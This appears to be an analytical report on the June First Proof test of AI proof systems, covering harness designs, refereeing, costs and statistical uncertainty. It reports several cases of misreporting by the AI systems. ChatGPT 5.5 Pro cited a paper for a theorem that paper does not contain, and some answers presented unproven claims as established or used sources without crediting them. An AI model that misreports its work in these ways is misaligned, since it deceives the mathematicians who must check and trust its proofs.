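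GPT-5.5 Pro also went through the logs and estimated how far each attempt had got after each round. By its estimate, ProofCouncil solved some problems only after several rounds of criticism, and on others it kept patching the same part of a proof without getting closer to a solution. These estimates are one model's assessment of its own work, so they deserve some caution. The team suggests running several author-critic pairs in parallel to explore different strategies, but this would cost far more than the roughly $213 spent per problem.

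The team published one result from the trial in full, on Erdős Problem 539. Take a set *A* of *n* positive integers and, for every pair *a*, *b* in *A*, divide *a* by the greatest common divisor of *a* and *b*. How few different results can this give? If *h*(*n*) is the smallest possible number, the published bounds were, up to constant factors,

$$n^{1/2} \le h(n) \le n^{2/3}.$$

The upper bound comes from numbers of the form $2^i 3^j$. For a whole number *W*, *i* and *j* run from 0 to $W^2$, with their sum between $W^2$ and $W^2+W-1$. This gives at least $W^3/2$ numbers. Dividing two of them as described gives a power of 2, a power of 3, or a product of both whose exponents add up to less than *W*. There are at most $3W^2$ such results, which is about $n^{2/3}$.

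ProofCouncil found a way to build better sets from existing ones. It pairs up the elements of two copies of a set and arranges the pairs in *W* levels, each shifted far from the next. The shift is so large that when two pairs come from different levels, one half of the comparison cancels completely and contributes nothing new. One such step lowers the exponent from 2/3 to 4/7, the next to 8/15, and so on towards 1/2. If the number of steps grows with *n*, this gives

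$$h(n) \le n^{1/2}e^{C\sqrt{\log n}}$$

for some constant *C*. The second factor grows more slowly than any power of *n*, so 1/2 is the right exponent, although the exact growth of *h*(*n*) remains open. Human experts checked the proof, and the proof checker Lean confirmed the value of the exponent.

Béla Bollobás and Imre Leader had obtained at least part of this result earlier. A 2009 abstract for a talk by Leader announced that 2/3 was not the best exponent. Schmitt and colleagues know of no written proof and do not know what bound Bollobás and Leader had found, so they claim no priority over that announcement.

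### The UCLA Moonshot Harness

The second harness came from a team of 14 at UCLA, six of them principal investigators. First Proof published the harness's code, but the official report gives little detail about its design. Unlike ProofCouncil, the harness did not use models from other companies.

The UCLA harness's logged token counts varied by only a factor of about four across the problems, compared with a factor of 46 for ProofCouncil. On Problem 7, which all four systems solved, the UCLA harness wrote 2.2 million tokens and ProofCouncil wrote 220,000. The UCLA harness apparently goes through a long process even when the problem is easy, which makes it expensive.

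It was also used outside the test, in Hair and Sahai's *List Recovery for Random Low-Rate Linear Codes* (2026). The paper is about error-correcting codes, which protect messages against transmission errors. A code is a set of allowed strings, called codewords, each with *n* symbols. Given a list of *ℓ* possible symbols for each position, Hair and Sahai studied how many codewords agree with the lists in at least a share 1 − *α* of the positions. A simple counting argument shows that, for a code with enough codewords, some choice of lists makes this number about *ℓ*/(1 − *α*). Hair and Sahai prove that for a certain kind of random code the number is very unlikely to be much larger, even when the lists are very long.

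They had first found a weaker version. They then gave the question to the UCLA harness without describing their approach, and it returned a better proof, which they checked by hand. The same base model could not prove the theorem when they asked it directly. The proof adapts a 2008 argument about reconstructing a set of points from its projections, so the AI again did well by applying a known method to a new setting.

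This shows that the harness can improve on its base model, but it is a single success that the team chose to publish, and Sahai is one of the harness's principal investigators. Tao's complaint that company announcements leave out failures also applies here. The June test is better evidence, and in it the harness solved as many problems as ChatGPT 5.5 Pro did with one prompt per problem.

### The prompt for ChatGPT 5.5 Pro

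Mehtaab Sawhney of OpenAI wrote the prompt, and First Proof used it unchanged for all ten problems with the reasoning effort at its highest setting. The prompt requires a complete and rigorous proof, with a proof or careful citation for every intermediate statement. The proof must be clearly structured into lemmas and theorems and written as a LaTeX document that meets the usual standards of mathematical writing. The model is told to work very hard and "not return until a complete proof is achieved".

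This last instruction does not allow an honest partial answer, which may have encouraged the model to cover up gaps. On Problem 4, ChatGPT 5.5 Pro cited an earlier paper by Guth for a theorem that is not in that paper and that was essentially the statement to be proved. ProofCouncil also failed on this problem, but it had been instructed to list open gaps, and its answer made clear that it had not proved the main result. This is only one example, and language models invent references under many kinds of prompts, but it would be easy to test a version of the prompt that allows the model to admit failure.

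ChatGPT 5.5 Pro was run with a single prompt, but on nine of the problems the logs show between 60,000 and 150,000 input tokens, far more than the prompt and the problem could account for. The rest was probably web search results or text passed between the models that the system combines internally. For Problem 6 the input rounds to zero, so the system seems to have produced an essentially flawless proof with hardly any outside material.

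That answer came from a separate retry. ProofCouncil submitted nothing for Problem 6 after repeated errors from OpenAI's API, and the official report mentions no second attempt for it. Abouzaid and colleagues do not explain the difference. One possible reason is that the rules require a harness to handle such errors itself, while a single query is easy to resend.

### Momus and its technical faults

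Sanjeev Arora and Liam Fowl of Princeton University developed Momus. As with the UCLA harness, the official report names the base model and the team but does not describe the design. Momus wrote 78 million tokens, about four times as many as the UCLA harness, and finished in about eight hours, while the other two harnesses took around 23 hours.

Momus also wrote about twice as many tokens as it read. For the UCLA harness the ratio was reversed, and ProofCouncil read about 15 times as many tokens as it wrote, as expected of a system that repeatedly sends its drafts and notes back for review. Momus may therefore have devoted more of its effort to new attempts and less to reviewing old ones, or Gemini may simply reason at greater length.

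The Princeton team told Abouzaid and colleagues that at least four calls in the run showed signs of a timeout or a race condition, an error in which the result depends on which of several simultaneous processes finishes first. One sign was that the orchestrator had inserted "Disclaimer" statements into the output. The official report does not say which problems this affected.

The faults may have hurt Momus's results, but they probably do not explain most of its failures. It passed only Problem 7. On Problems 1 and 8 it tried to prove the wrong answer, and on Problem 10 it worked from a made-up definition. These look like ordinary mathematical mistakes, although a corrupted call could have removed a check that would have caught one of them. Only a second run could show how much the faults mattered, but the solutions were already public by the time the faults were.

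## How the referees graded the answers

Abouzaid and colleagues set no grading scheme for the February test, and nobody graded the answers officially. Mathematicians discussed the submissions on a public message board. Moskowitz reports that the organisers soon found some of the answers nearly impossible to check. For June, they borrowed the procedure of a mathematics journal, in which specialists report on a paper and the editors decide, and shortened it to a few days. Castelvecchi calls the June test the first to combine research-level questions, problems absent from the training data and formal grading by mathematicians.

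### From the reports to a decision

Each problem's author suggested mathematicians qualified to grade the answers. After several rounds of invitations, three had agreed for each problem, 30 in total. The editors gave every answer a random animal name, such as Ocelot, Badger or Marmot, and assigned it to two or three referees, depending on how intricate it looked. They based the number partly on quick opinions from the problem authors. For Problem 1, for example, three referees read the UCLA harness's answer and two read each of the others.

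The referees met at Harvard's Center of Mathematical Sciences and Applications on 4 and 5 June. Abouzaid and colleagues asked them to give the most weight to correctness, but also to assess the writing, the citations and whether the answer contained new ideas. Referees could ask each other mathematical questions for clarification, but had to make their own judgements. The editors then read the reports and made a single decision on each answer. They published the reports and decisions, with their reasoning, on 10 June.

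### The four grades

| Grade | Meaning | Result | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Essentially flawless | Any disagreements are about style | Pass | 5 |
| Minor revisions | A few errors that are easy to correct | Pass | 12 |
| Major revisions | A flaw in carrying out the strategy that takes significant work to address | Fail | 3 |
| Reject | The strategy is not clearly salvageable | Fail | 19 |

The line between minor and major revisions determines whether an answer passes, and some referees asked the editors where to draw it. For an answer with a mathematical error or gap, the editors told them to imagine that a mathematician with the right expertise had repaired it. Referees should ask for minor revisions if they would trust that repair without checking it, and major revisions if they would need to see it. The length of the repair does not matter. This seems right, because a page of routine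 calculation may be safer to accept unread than one new line at the hardest step.

The editors also told the referees that a comprehensible and mathematically correct answer could not be graded below minor revisions, however bad its writing or citations. This rule seems to have affected more of the passing answers than the test for errors did. In the editors' summaries of the 12 answers that received minor revisions, nearly all the complaints are about writing or citations. One exception is a step in the UCLA harness's answer to Problem 2 that was unclear but turned out to follow from a formula in linear algebra textbooks. ChatGPT 5.5 Pro's answer to the same problem cited a 1930 paper for a smooth surface, but the surface in that paper is not fully smooth. The referees let this pass because the reference was easy to fix.

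"Minor revisions" therefore usually meant correct mathematics with poor presentation, not an answer nearly ready for a journal, although Moskowitz describes the grade as "publishable with minor revisions". The UCLA harness's answer to Problem 7 passed, but the referees agreed that it would not meet publication standards. ProofCouncil's answer to Problem 2 also passed, but the editors wrote that a journal would probably have rejected it immediately, because it followed Schwartz's paper line by line in places without citing it. *From Solvers to Research* (2026), a survey of AI in mathematics, also warns that the grade does not by itself mean an answer is ready to publish. Nine of the survey's authors worked on the UCLA harness, so this warning goes against their own interest.

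The rule was also more lenient than at least one participant had expected. According to Gilbert's account of the plans in April, the proofs would "have to get citations correct". Several passing answers would have failed if the editors had enforced that. The lenient rule makes sense for a test of whether AI can find proofs, since a proof that does not credit its sources still proves the theorem. But readers who take "solved" to mean that a journal would accept the answer will overestimate the systems.

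### A borderline case

Referees were split between rejection and major revisions for ProofCouncil's answer to Problem 8. ProofCouncil tried to prove that the matroid's symmetry extends to the larger family of objects, which is the right answer. At the central step, however, it presented a claim as a known fact when the claim does not appear in the literature. Of the two sources it cited, one proves a special case and the other is irrelevant.

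Under their test, the editors could not ask for minor revisions, because it was unclear how to fill the gap and a referee would have had to read any repair before trusting it. The choice between major revisions and rejection depended on whether the strategy was salvageable. The referees thought the missing claim was probably true, and after spending a lot of time on it they had some ideas for a proof, which favoured major revisions. But they also agreed that a proof would take substantial work, and nobody had carried one out. This favoured rejection, and the editors rejected the answer.

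ChatGPT 5.5 Pro's answer to Problem 10 had a similar defect but got the higher grade. It did not prove the main technical result it needed, and it cited a paper without explaining how to apply it. One referee placed the answer between major revisions and rejection, but all three eventually recommended major revisions, partly because the rest of the strategy seemed coherent. The two failing grades are therefore hard to compare across problems, though this does not change how many problems any system solved.

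The referees also gave "reject" to answers of very different value. On Problem 4, ProofCouncil made some progress beyond the existing literature and admitted that its proof was incomplete, while ChatGPT 5.5 Pro relied on the theorem it had invented. ProofCouncil's answer could be useful to a mathematician, but ChatGPT's could only waste their time. For the third batch, First Proof (2026) introduced negative scores for wrong answers and had referees grade correctness, exposition and attribution separately.

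The four grades are meant for answers that attempt a complete proof, so they did not fit Problem 3 well. ProofCouncil settled the weighted-coin question for only some values of *p*, and settling the rest would be more than a minor revision. The answer still passed, with all three referees recommending minor revisions because of missing citations and a missed connection to a known conjecture. They probably compared it with the human solution, which was also partial. Their decision was reasonable, but it does not follow from the definitions of the grades.

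### How far the referees agreed

How often the referees agreed can be inferred from a dataset built from their reports and used in *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (Barkallah, Bailey and colleagues, 2026). The dataset excludes one of the four systems and includes only answers that the referees unanimously judged either to need at least major revisions or to be essentially flawless. It contains 13 flawed answers and three correct ones. The remaining systems, ProofCouncil, the UCLA harness and ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, had exactly 13 failing answers between them, so no referee recommended a pass for any of those 13.

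The referees agreed less about the top grade. Only three of the five essentially flawless answers are in the dataset, so at least one referee had apparently asked for revisions to each of the other two. On Problem 1, one referee rated ProofCouncil's answer essentially flawless and another wanted minor revisions, and the editors chose minor revisions. None of these disagreements affected whether an answer passed.

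Scientific American attributes the uncertainty in the final scores to answers that fell on the edge of a "somewhat murky threshold". In the official report, ProofCouncil's score is uncertain, at six or seven, only because the answer to Problem 6 is missing.

The agreement would be stronger evidence if the referees had worked separately. The official report calls them independent, but it also says that the referees of Problem 8 "debated" the grade, which goes beyond asking for clarification. Perhaps "debated" only means that their reports differed. If one referee did tell another about a fatal error, the final decision was probably more accurate, but their two reports count as only one discovery of the error.

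### Who was blind to what

The official report describes the grading as "double blind". At a journal, this normally means that authors and referees do not know each other's identities, but the editor knows both. Similarly, in the June test the editors could see which system had written each answer, but the referees could not. Each of the ten problems had three referees, and each referee saw at most four answers, which left little chance to learn a system's style from one problem to the next.

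The editors' knowledge matters because they chose how many referees read each answer, explained the boundaries between the grades and made the final decisions. They had also asked AI companies for donations. In practice, though, they had little room to favour a system because the referees consistently agreed on what should fail. Anyone can also compare the editors' decisions with the published reports.

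Moskowitz goes further than the official report, saying that even the people who ran the systems knew them only by letter. It is hard to see how this could have been true throughout, because First Proof had to copy each team's code onto a machine and get access keys from the teams. The two accounts could both be true if the editors knew the identities and somebody else started the runs. Blinding matters less at this stage because a script handled most of the process. But a person still had to decide whether to retry a failed query or repair a formatting error, and those decisions could have helped one system more than another.

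The organisers kept the referees' names secret and barred photographers from the meeting. Gilbert, writing about the workshop in April, mentions that participants worried about attacks on social media and did not want their names to lend extra prestige to the project or the AI companies. One referee can still be identified from the official report as Schwartz, who wrote Problem 2. The referee noticed that the UCLA harness's answer to that problem cited two older papers and found it "pretty shocking that mine is not". The missing paper was by Schwartz.

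So an author seems to have graded answers to his own problem. Schwartz knew the subject extremely well, but the systems had used his work without crediting it, which could have made him less impartial. The answer still passed. The official report says that authors suggested referees, but not whether they could suggest themselves. In a small field, the people an author suggests are likely to be colleagues, though they are often the only ones who can check the answer quickly.

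A larger gap in the design was the lack of a human control group. All 39 answers graded in June came from the four AI systems. Each of the authors' own proofs had been checked separately by one expert weeks earlier, and some authors had revised theirs afterwards. The referees therefore knew that every answer they graded came from an AI, and there is no way to tell how they would have graded a mathematician's proof under the same conditions. They may have been stricter because they expected mistakes, or more generous because they were impressed.

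Adding a human-written control would have been difficult. Several reports compare an AI's ideas with those in the author's solution, so at least some referees had read that solution and would have recognised it. The organisers would have needed a second human proof of each problem, from someone who had solved it independently. Referees might still have recognised that proof as human by its writing. One referee called ProofCouncil's answer to Problem 7 "the closest facsimile" to a mathematician's work, which suggests that the others were easy to recognise as AI.

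### How hard the answers were to check

Thirty people working for two days is 60 working days, or about a day and a half per answer. ChatGPT 5.5 Pro took less than six hours to write nine of its ten answers. Abouzaid told Moskowitz that one of the main findings was "how hard it is to check these solutions", and Williams described the grading to Scientific American as "kind of a painful, thankless task".

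Grading was difficult partly because many answers, according to Srivastava, gave plenty of citations for routine steps and less explanation for the hardest ones. Mathematicians usually do the opposite, so a reader can tell from the amount of explanation where to be careful. ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, for example, presented its answer to Problem 5 as a complete proof. It correctly identified the "key point" but justified it by misquoting a theorem. The theorem guarantees a property almost everywhere, meaning that any exceptions are negligible in a precise sense, but the proof needed it everywhere. The editors noted that a non-expert would have trouble finding this error.

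Correct answers could be just as tiring to read. The UCLA harness's proof for Problem 6 was essentially flawless, but a referee found it "quite difficult to check line-by-line" because the technical arguments were tangled together and had no stated motivation. Its answer to Problem 1 proved things that no mathematician would have bothered to prove. According to Moskowitz, some correct answers took a mathematician hours to decipher. In *For centuries, math has been a human endeavor* (Johnson, 2026), Martin Hairer, a Fields medallist who co-wrote the February paper, made a similar complaint about AI proofs in general. He said that it takes a lot of effort to convince yourself that one is right, and that AI "somehow doesn't write in an honest way".

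Repairing an answer can take even longer than checking it. One referee estimated that an expert would need two days to a week to fix ProofCouncil's answer to Problem 10. The problem's author estimated that a strong graduate student might take two or three weeks to prove the result from scratch. The AI's draft could therefore still save time, but only if someone had already worked out that its approach was sound.

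### Can machines do the grading?

The automatic method that takes the least work is to have a language model compare an answer with the published solution. *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026) tested a harness called Ansatz this way on the October problems, and describes the resulting grades as comparisons of statements rather than reviews of proofs. Four of the ten June problems supplied the statement and asked for a proof, so comparing statements would have been nearly useless on them. ChatGPT 5.5 Pro's answer to Problem 4 would have matched perfectly even though it included an invented theorem.

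The most reliable way to check a proof is to write it in a formal language such as Lean, so that a computer can check every step. Barkallah and colleagues point out that formal libraries still lack much of modern mathematics and that formalising a research result can take months or years. This has been changing quickly. OpenAI released results on 372 open problems in October, and *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that 42% came with a complete Lean certificate. When a proof has a certificate, a person only has to check that the formal statement matches the original problem. In a test like First Proof, this would remove most of the referees' work on correctness, but they would still have to judge novelty and citations.

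Barkallah and colleagues propose an intermediate method called pseudo-formalization. A language model rewrites the proof as a series of short modules. Each module states its premises and conclusion and gives an argument in ordinary mathematical language. A module can use the conclusions of other modules, as long as the reasoning is never circular. The model then checks each module separately, assuming that the modules it relies on are correct. Finally, it reviews the objections, filters out those that don't matter and reports the errors.

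Splitting up the proof helps because models tend to get worse at a task as the text gets longer. In one example from the paper, a solution to a contest problem shows that a set cannot contain both a number *d* and −*d*. It later uses this as if all the nonzero numbers in the set had the same sign, which does not follow, since the set {1, −2} satisfies the first condition but not the second. The checker caught the mistake once the two statements were next to each other in a short module.

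To test the method on research mathematics, the team turned the June referee reports into a benchmark of the 16 answers with unanimous referees. Because several referees often reported the same error, GPT-5.5 merged their reports into a list of 24 errors, each with the exact passage and an explanation. A checker must find and explain the errors, and GPT-5.5 decides whether the checker's explanations match the referees'.

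The checker was also GPT-5.5, set to high reasoning effort. It could search the web, but the team blocked GitHub and First Proof's website, where it could have found the referee reports. Before looking for errors, it checked whether the answer addressed the problem at all. This precaution is useful because the UCLA harness's answer to Problem 4 proved a weaker theorem than the one in the question.

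The team measured recall, the share of the referees' errors that the checker found, and precision, the share of its objections that matched one of those errors. They compared pseudo-formalization with a baseline in which the same model reads the original proof directly:

| Method, single run | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| Direct reading | 0.54 | 0.76 |
| Pseudo-formalization | 0.66 | 0.77 |

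Repeating the check and combining the results raised the recall of pseudo-formalization to 0.71, while direct reading hardly improved. The benchmark contains only 24 errors, so the difference between the methods in a single run is about three errors and could easily be partly luck. Pseudo-formalization also beat direct reading on a larger set of 100 research papers with known errors. But a smaller model still missed roughly 40% of those errors after eight runs with either method.

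The precision figure may be too low. The team treats the referees' list of errors as complete, but a referee who has found a fatal gap has little reason to look for every other mistake. Some of the checker's "false" objections could therefore point to real errors. The figure could also be too high, because the same model prepared the list, looked for the errors and judged the matches. Abouzaid, one of First Proof's editors, is a co-author of the paper.

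A checker with these results could save referees time by pointing them to suspicious passages, though they would have to dismiss about one objection in four. It could not replace them, because it misses about a third of the errors, and a single missed error can turn a failing answer into a pass. The benchmark also leaves out all 12 answers that received minor revisions, so it provides little evidence about whether a machine could distinguish minor from major revisions.

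## The scores, the costs and what ten problems can show

ProofCouncil passed on six problems, the UCLA harness and ChatGPT 5.5 Pro on five each, and Momus on one. The table shows the editors' decision on each of the 39 answers, where "flawless" means "essentially flawless". An answer passed if the decision was flawless or minor revisions.

| Problem | ProofCouncil | UCLA Moonshot Harness | ChatGPT 5.5 Pro | Momus |
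|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Computability theory | Minor | Minor | Minor | Reject |
| 2. Discrete geometry | Minor | Minor | Minor | Reject |
| 3. Discrete probability | Minor | Reject | Reject | Reject |
| 4. Metric geometry | Reject | Reject | Reject | Reject |
| 5. Stochastic partial differential equations | Flawless | Reject | Reject | Reject |
| 6. Lattice theory | No answer | Flawless | Flawless | Reject |
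| 7. Combinatorial topology | Flawless | Minor | Flawless | Minor |
| 8. Matroids and tropical geometry | Reject | Major | Reject | Reject |
| 9. Algebraic combinatorics | Minor | Minor | Minor | Reject |
| 10. Von Neumann algebras | Major | Reject | Major | Reject |
| Passed | 6 | 5 | 5 | 1 |

The UCLA harness and ChatGPT 5.5 Pro received passing grades on the same five problems. ProofCouncil passed four of those and was the only system to pass Problems 3 and 5.

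The ranking depends on where one draws the line:

| What counts as solved | ProofCouncil | UCLA | ChatGPT 5.5 Pro | Momus | At least one system |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flawless only | 2 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 3 |
| Flawless or minor revisions | 6 | 5 | 5 | 1 | 7 |
| Major revisions as well | 7 | 6 | 6 | 1 | 9 |

If only flawless answers count, ProofCouncil loses its lead and ties with a single prompt to its base model. This standard is stricter mainly about writing and citations, and a single decision can change the ranking. ChatGPT 5.5 Pro is ahead of the UCLA harness here only because of Problem 7, where both had a correct argument but the referees thought UCLA's was far too long.

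The last column of the table shows that seven problems had at least one passing answer, but no single system passed on seven. *From Solvers to Research* points out that this is a union over systems, not a 70% score for any of them. Adding more systems can raise this count but never lower it. If two systems each solved half of all problems and their successes were independent, together they would solve 75%. To get all seven solutions in June, a mathematician would have had to run ProofCouncil with either ChatGPT 5.5 Pro or the UCLA harness, and then work out which answers were correct, because 22 of the 39 answers in the test failed.

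In *Nature*, Castelvecchi ranked the UCLA harness second, ahead of OpenAI, without giving a score for either. Nothing in the editors' decisions supports that order. Scientific American credited ChatGPT 5.5 Pro with "four to five" correct answers, so a lower count may have been circulating when the reporters did their interviews. With four, ChatGPT would have come third. The doubtful answer could have been the one to Problem 2, which contained a wrong citation, or the one to Problem 6, which needed a second try. These are guesses, and Castelvecchi may simply have followed the order in which the official report lists the systems.

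### Six or seven

ProofCouncil returned nothing on Problem 6 because OpenAI's API kept failing until the harness hit its time limit. Abouzaid and colleagues found it "plausible" that the answer would otherwise have been essentially flawless. ProofCouncil is built on GPT-5.5 Pro, whose single-prompt entry had a flawless answer to this problem. On the other nine problems, ProofCouncil got a better grade than that entry on two and the same grade on seven.

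Borderline grades, which Scientific American gives as the explanation, cannot account for a seventh problem. The only other candidates are Problems 4, 8 and 10, and no referee recommended passing ProofCouncil's answer to any of them.

The organisers later seem to have settled on seven correct answers for ProofCouncil. According to First Proof's press release of October 2026, ProofCouncil answered nine problems correctly, two more than in June, which implies seven in June. The same sentence implies five for OpenAI's model, which matches the June decisions. Either the organisers had decided to credit the missing answer or somebody miscounted, and the release gives no explanation. Schmitt and colleagues, who built ProofCouncil and would gain from the higher number, claim only six and leave Problem 6 out of their analysis.

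ProofCouncil might well have solved it, since both of the other systems built on GPT-5.5 Pro did, and ProofCouncil also passed all four of the remaining problems that those two solved. The main reason for doubt is that a model can fail on a problem it usually solves. *Autonomous disproofs of the sum-product conjecture over $\mathbb R$ with GPT-5.5 Pro* (2026) reports that the same model disproved the conjecture in seven of eight separate trials. The conjecture is, roughly, that a finite set of numbers must produce either nearly as many different sums or nearly as many different products as its size allows. Each trial had three rounds, in which the model planned a proof, wrote it out and then reviewed it. Writing the proof seemed to be harder when the plan was worse, so chance differences between plans could affect the result.

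A chance of around 90% on Problem 6 therefore seems reasonable. ProofCouncil's submissions deserve a score of six under the rules, though it could probably prove seven of the problems.

ProofCouncil officially beat its base model, ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, by six problems to five, but ChatGPT's answer to Problem 6 came from a separate retry, which ProofCouncil did not get. If both had been allowed a retry, the score would probably have been seven to five. If neither had, it would have been six to four, assuming that ChatGPT's first try produced nothing usable. Treating the two systems alike therefore gives ProofCouncil a two-problem lead in either case.

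### What the answers cost

| System | Total cost | Spent on problems it failed | Cost per solved problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil | $3,186 | $1,945 | $531 |
| UCLA Moonshot Harness | $4,799 | $2,833 | $960 |
| ChatGPT 5.5 Pro | $117 | $59 | $23 |
| Momus | $1,014 | $898 | $1,014 |

The first three totals are what the AI companies billed. Momus's logs record only tokens, so Abouzaid and colleagues calculated its cost from Google's list prices of $2 per million input tokens and $12 per million output tokens. ProofCouncil's total excludes Problem 6, which is missing from its log.

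Much of the difference in cost between the harnesses comes from the price of the base model. Momus wrote about four times as many tokens as the UCLA harness and cost about a fifth as much. At the UCLA harness's average cost per output token, Momus's run would have cost nearly $19,000. ProofCouncil read 289 million tokens, far more than any other system, but most were cached, meaning the provider had already processed them and charged much less to read them again.

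The UCLA harness cost 41 times as much as ChatGPT 5.5 Pro and solved the same problems. Among the problems both failed, it did better on Problem 8 and worse on Problem 10. Abouzaid and colleagues conclude that academic teams can build harnesses that improve on their base models at a substantial cost. Among the systems built on GPT-5.5 Pro, only ProofCouncil's score supports this conclusion. Momus's result may also support it, since Gemini 3.1 Pro had failed Problem 7 in the April screen, though under tighter conditions.

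On the nine problems that both systems answered, ProofCouncil cost $3,186 and solved six, while ChatGPT 5.5 Pro cost $106 and solved four. That is $3,080 more for two more solutions, or $1,540 each. The runs that produced those two solutions cost much less, $712 for Problem 3 and $313 for Problem 5. Most of the remaining difference went to equally intensive attempts at problems that ProofCouncil failed to solve.

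The worst case was Problem 4, where ProofCouncil spent $951, more than any system spent on any other problem, and produced a partial answer that the editors rejected. ChatGPT 5.5 Pro failed on the same problem for $10. Abouzaid told Scientific American that the systems had "in some cases" charged almost $1,000 for a wrong answer. ProofCouncil's attempt at Problem 4 was the only failure that cost close to that much. The next most expensive was the UCLA harness's attempt at Problem 8, which cost $757.

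Trying the cheaper ChatGPT 5.5 Pro first and using the ProofCouncil harness only where it failed would have saved very little in June, because ProofCouncil quickly finished the four problems that both systems solved, for $215 in total. A cap of $500 per problem would have saved $836, but it would also have cut short the work on Problem 3, which ProofCouncil went on to pass. During the run, Problems 3 and 4 were probably hard to tell apart, because the critic never accepted an answer to either. Schmitt and colleagues did not optimise the system for cost, and they suggest better stopping rules and cheaper models for the simpler tasks.

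Abouzaid worries that future grant proposals will contain large budget lines for tokens bought from technology companies. "I truly believe this is an economic question," he said, "about research funding and research productivity." First Proof's October release raises the related concern that access to computing could become a barrier to basic research in mathematics. By then the cost of a batch had fallen to $1,888 for ProofCouncil and $36 for OpenAI's model, although the models had also changed.

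A cost of $1,540 is less than a few weeks of one mathematician's salary, and Problem 5 took three mathematicians four to five weeks. But the sum is a serious obstacle for a mathematician who has no grant, or who wants to try 50 possible lemmas without knowing which are true. Building a harness also costs money. Schmitt and colleagues report a cost of roughly $213 per problem for their trial on open problems. At that rate, the 33 problems come to about $7,000, more than twice the cost of the official run.

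The bills also leave out the time it takes to check the answers, which for the cheap system is by far the larger cost. If a day of a specialist's time is worth $500, the referees' 60 working days come to about $770 per answer, and the full cost per solved problem is roughly:

- $1,560 for ChatGPT 5.5 Pro
- $1,680 for ProofCouncil
- $2,500 for the UCLA harness

When the cost of checking is included, ProofCouncil is only about 8% more expensive than ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, rather than 23 times as expensive. A mathematician working alone would spend less on checking than the June test did, so ChatGPT would keep more of its advantage in ordinary use. Even so, a wrong answer that costs $10 to produce is expensive if it takes a day to refute.

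### How much the scores could change

Six out of ten is a small sample. A 95% confidence interval gives a range of success rates compatible with such a result, and the method behind it should capture the true rate in about 95% of repeated tests. Wilson's method, which works reasonably well for small samples, gives the range as

$$\frac{\hat p+\dfrac{z^2}{2n}\pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}+\dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1+\dfrac{z^2}{n}},$$

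where $\hat p$ is the observed rate, *n* is the number of problems and *z* is 1.96 for a 95% interval. With $\hat p = 0.6$ and *n* = 10, this is 0.57 ± 0.26.

| Passed out of 10 | 95% interval |
|---|---|
| 1 (Momus) | 2% to 40% |
| 5 (UCLA, ChatGPT 5.5 Pro) | 24% to 76% |
| 6 (ProofCouncil) | 31% to 83% |
| 7 (ProofCouncil, with Problem 6) | 40% to 89% |

So ProofCouncil might solve anywhere from a third to four fifths of such problems, and that uncertainty matters much more than the argument over whether it scored six or seven.

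The calculation treats the ten problems as independent random draws from a large collection of similar ones, but the editors selected and screened them. The interval therefore applies, at best, to problems chosen in the same way, and is weak evidence about mathematical research in general. Focusing on the winner also introduces a slight upward bias, because the best of four scores is more likely than the others to have benefited from luck.

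The systems gave 39 answers, but to the same ten problems, so pooling their results does not make up for the small sample. The UCLA harness and ChatGPT 5.5 Pro passed and failed the same problems, so the second set of results adds almost nothing to the first.

First Proof ran each system once, so its results can't show which successes were reliable and which were lucky. A second run on the same ten problems could produce a different score. If ProofCouncil had a 7/8 chance of repeating each of its six successes, the rate at which GPT-5.5 Pro disproved the sum-product conjecture, it would repeat all six only 45% of the time. It might also solve a problem it had missed. The repeated runs by Balakin and colleagues suggest that 7/8 is optimistic for a model's hardest successes.

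Comparing two systems on the same problems removes some of the noise, because it no longer matters how hard the problems were overall. Only problems that one system passed and the other failed can favour either. ProofCouncil and ChatGPT 5.5 Pro both answered nine problems:

| | ChatGPT 5.5 Pro passed | ChatGPT 5.5 Pro failed |
|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil passed | 4 | 2 |
| ProofCouncil failed | 0 | 3 |

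The two systems' results differ on two problems. If the systems were equally good, each of these problems would be equally likely to favour either one, so both would favour the same system half the time. The two-sided *p*-value is therefore 0.5, whereas researchers usually look for a value below 0.05.

One system must win on at least six problems and lose on none for this test to give a *p*-value below 0.05. ProofCouncil's lead over Momus, five problems to none, gives 0.06. No two systems in the June First Proof test differ enough to meet the threshold, though crediting ProofCouncil with Problem 6 would raise its lead over Momus to six.

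The systems may still differ in quality. A harness that can call GPT-5.5 Pro any number of times is unlikely to be worse than one prompt to the same model, and the natural reading of these results is that the harness helps. But the count of solved problems isn't strong evidence of that benefit and can't show how large it is.

It is also unclear whether the benefit comes from ProofCouncil's design or from spending more. The $313 spent on ProofCouncil's work on Problem 5 would have paid for about 28 attempts by ChatGPT 5.5 Pro. If each attempt had only a 5% chance of success, the probability that at least one of the 28 would succeed is 76%. ChatGPT 5.5 Pro's one attempt in June failed, which is consistent with a 5% chance or a much higher one. *From Solvers to Research* therefore calls for comparisons at equal budgets, which nobody ran in June, to isolate what the coordination of several models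 contributes. Such a comparison would also need a way to pick the right answer from 28 candidates, which is part of what ProofCouncil's critic is for.

Larger tests would help, but they would be hard to organise. If ProofCouncil kept winning on two problems in nine and never lost, it would take about 27 problems to reach the usual standard of evidence. Estimating a success rate of around 60% to within ten percentage points would take about 90 problems, or nine batches of the June size, each with its own 30 referees. *From Solvers to Research* advises against pooling the June and October results to get a larger sample, because both the problems and the grading rules changed between them.

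## The seven problems that were solved

The answers that passed differed considerably in what they achieved. The referees passed a partial answer to Problem 3, a complete proof for Problem 5 that took a different route from the human proof, and three answers to Problem 2 that reworked the same published argument.

### Problem 3: the weighted coins

The question is for which *p* the weighted coin total reaches its average, *p*, with probability at least *p*, whatever the weights. Two or three equal coins are enough to rule out every *p* between 1/3 and 1 except 1/2. At *p* = 0.4, for instance, three coins of weight 1/3 reach the average with probability

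$$3 \times 0.4^2 \times 0.6 + 0.4^3 = 0.288 + 0.064 = 0.352,$$

which is less than 0.4. At *p* = 1/2, swapping heads and tails changes nothing, so the total is as likely to be at least 1/2 as at most 1/2, and the inequality holds.

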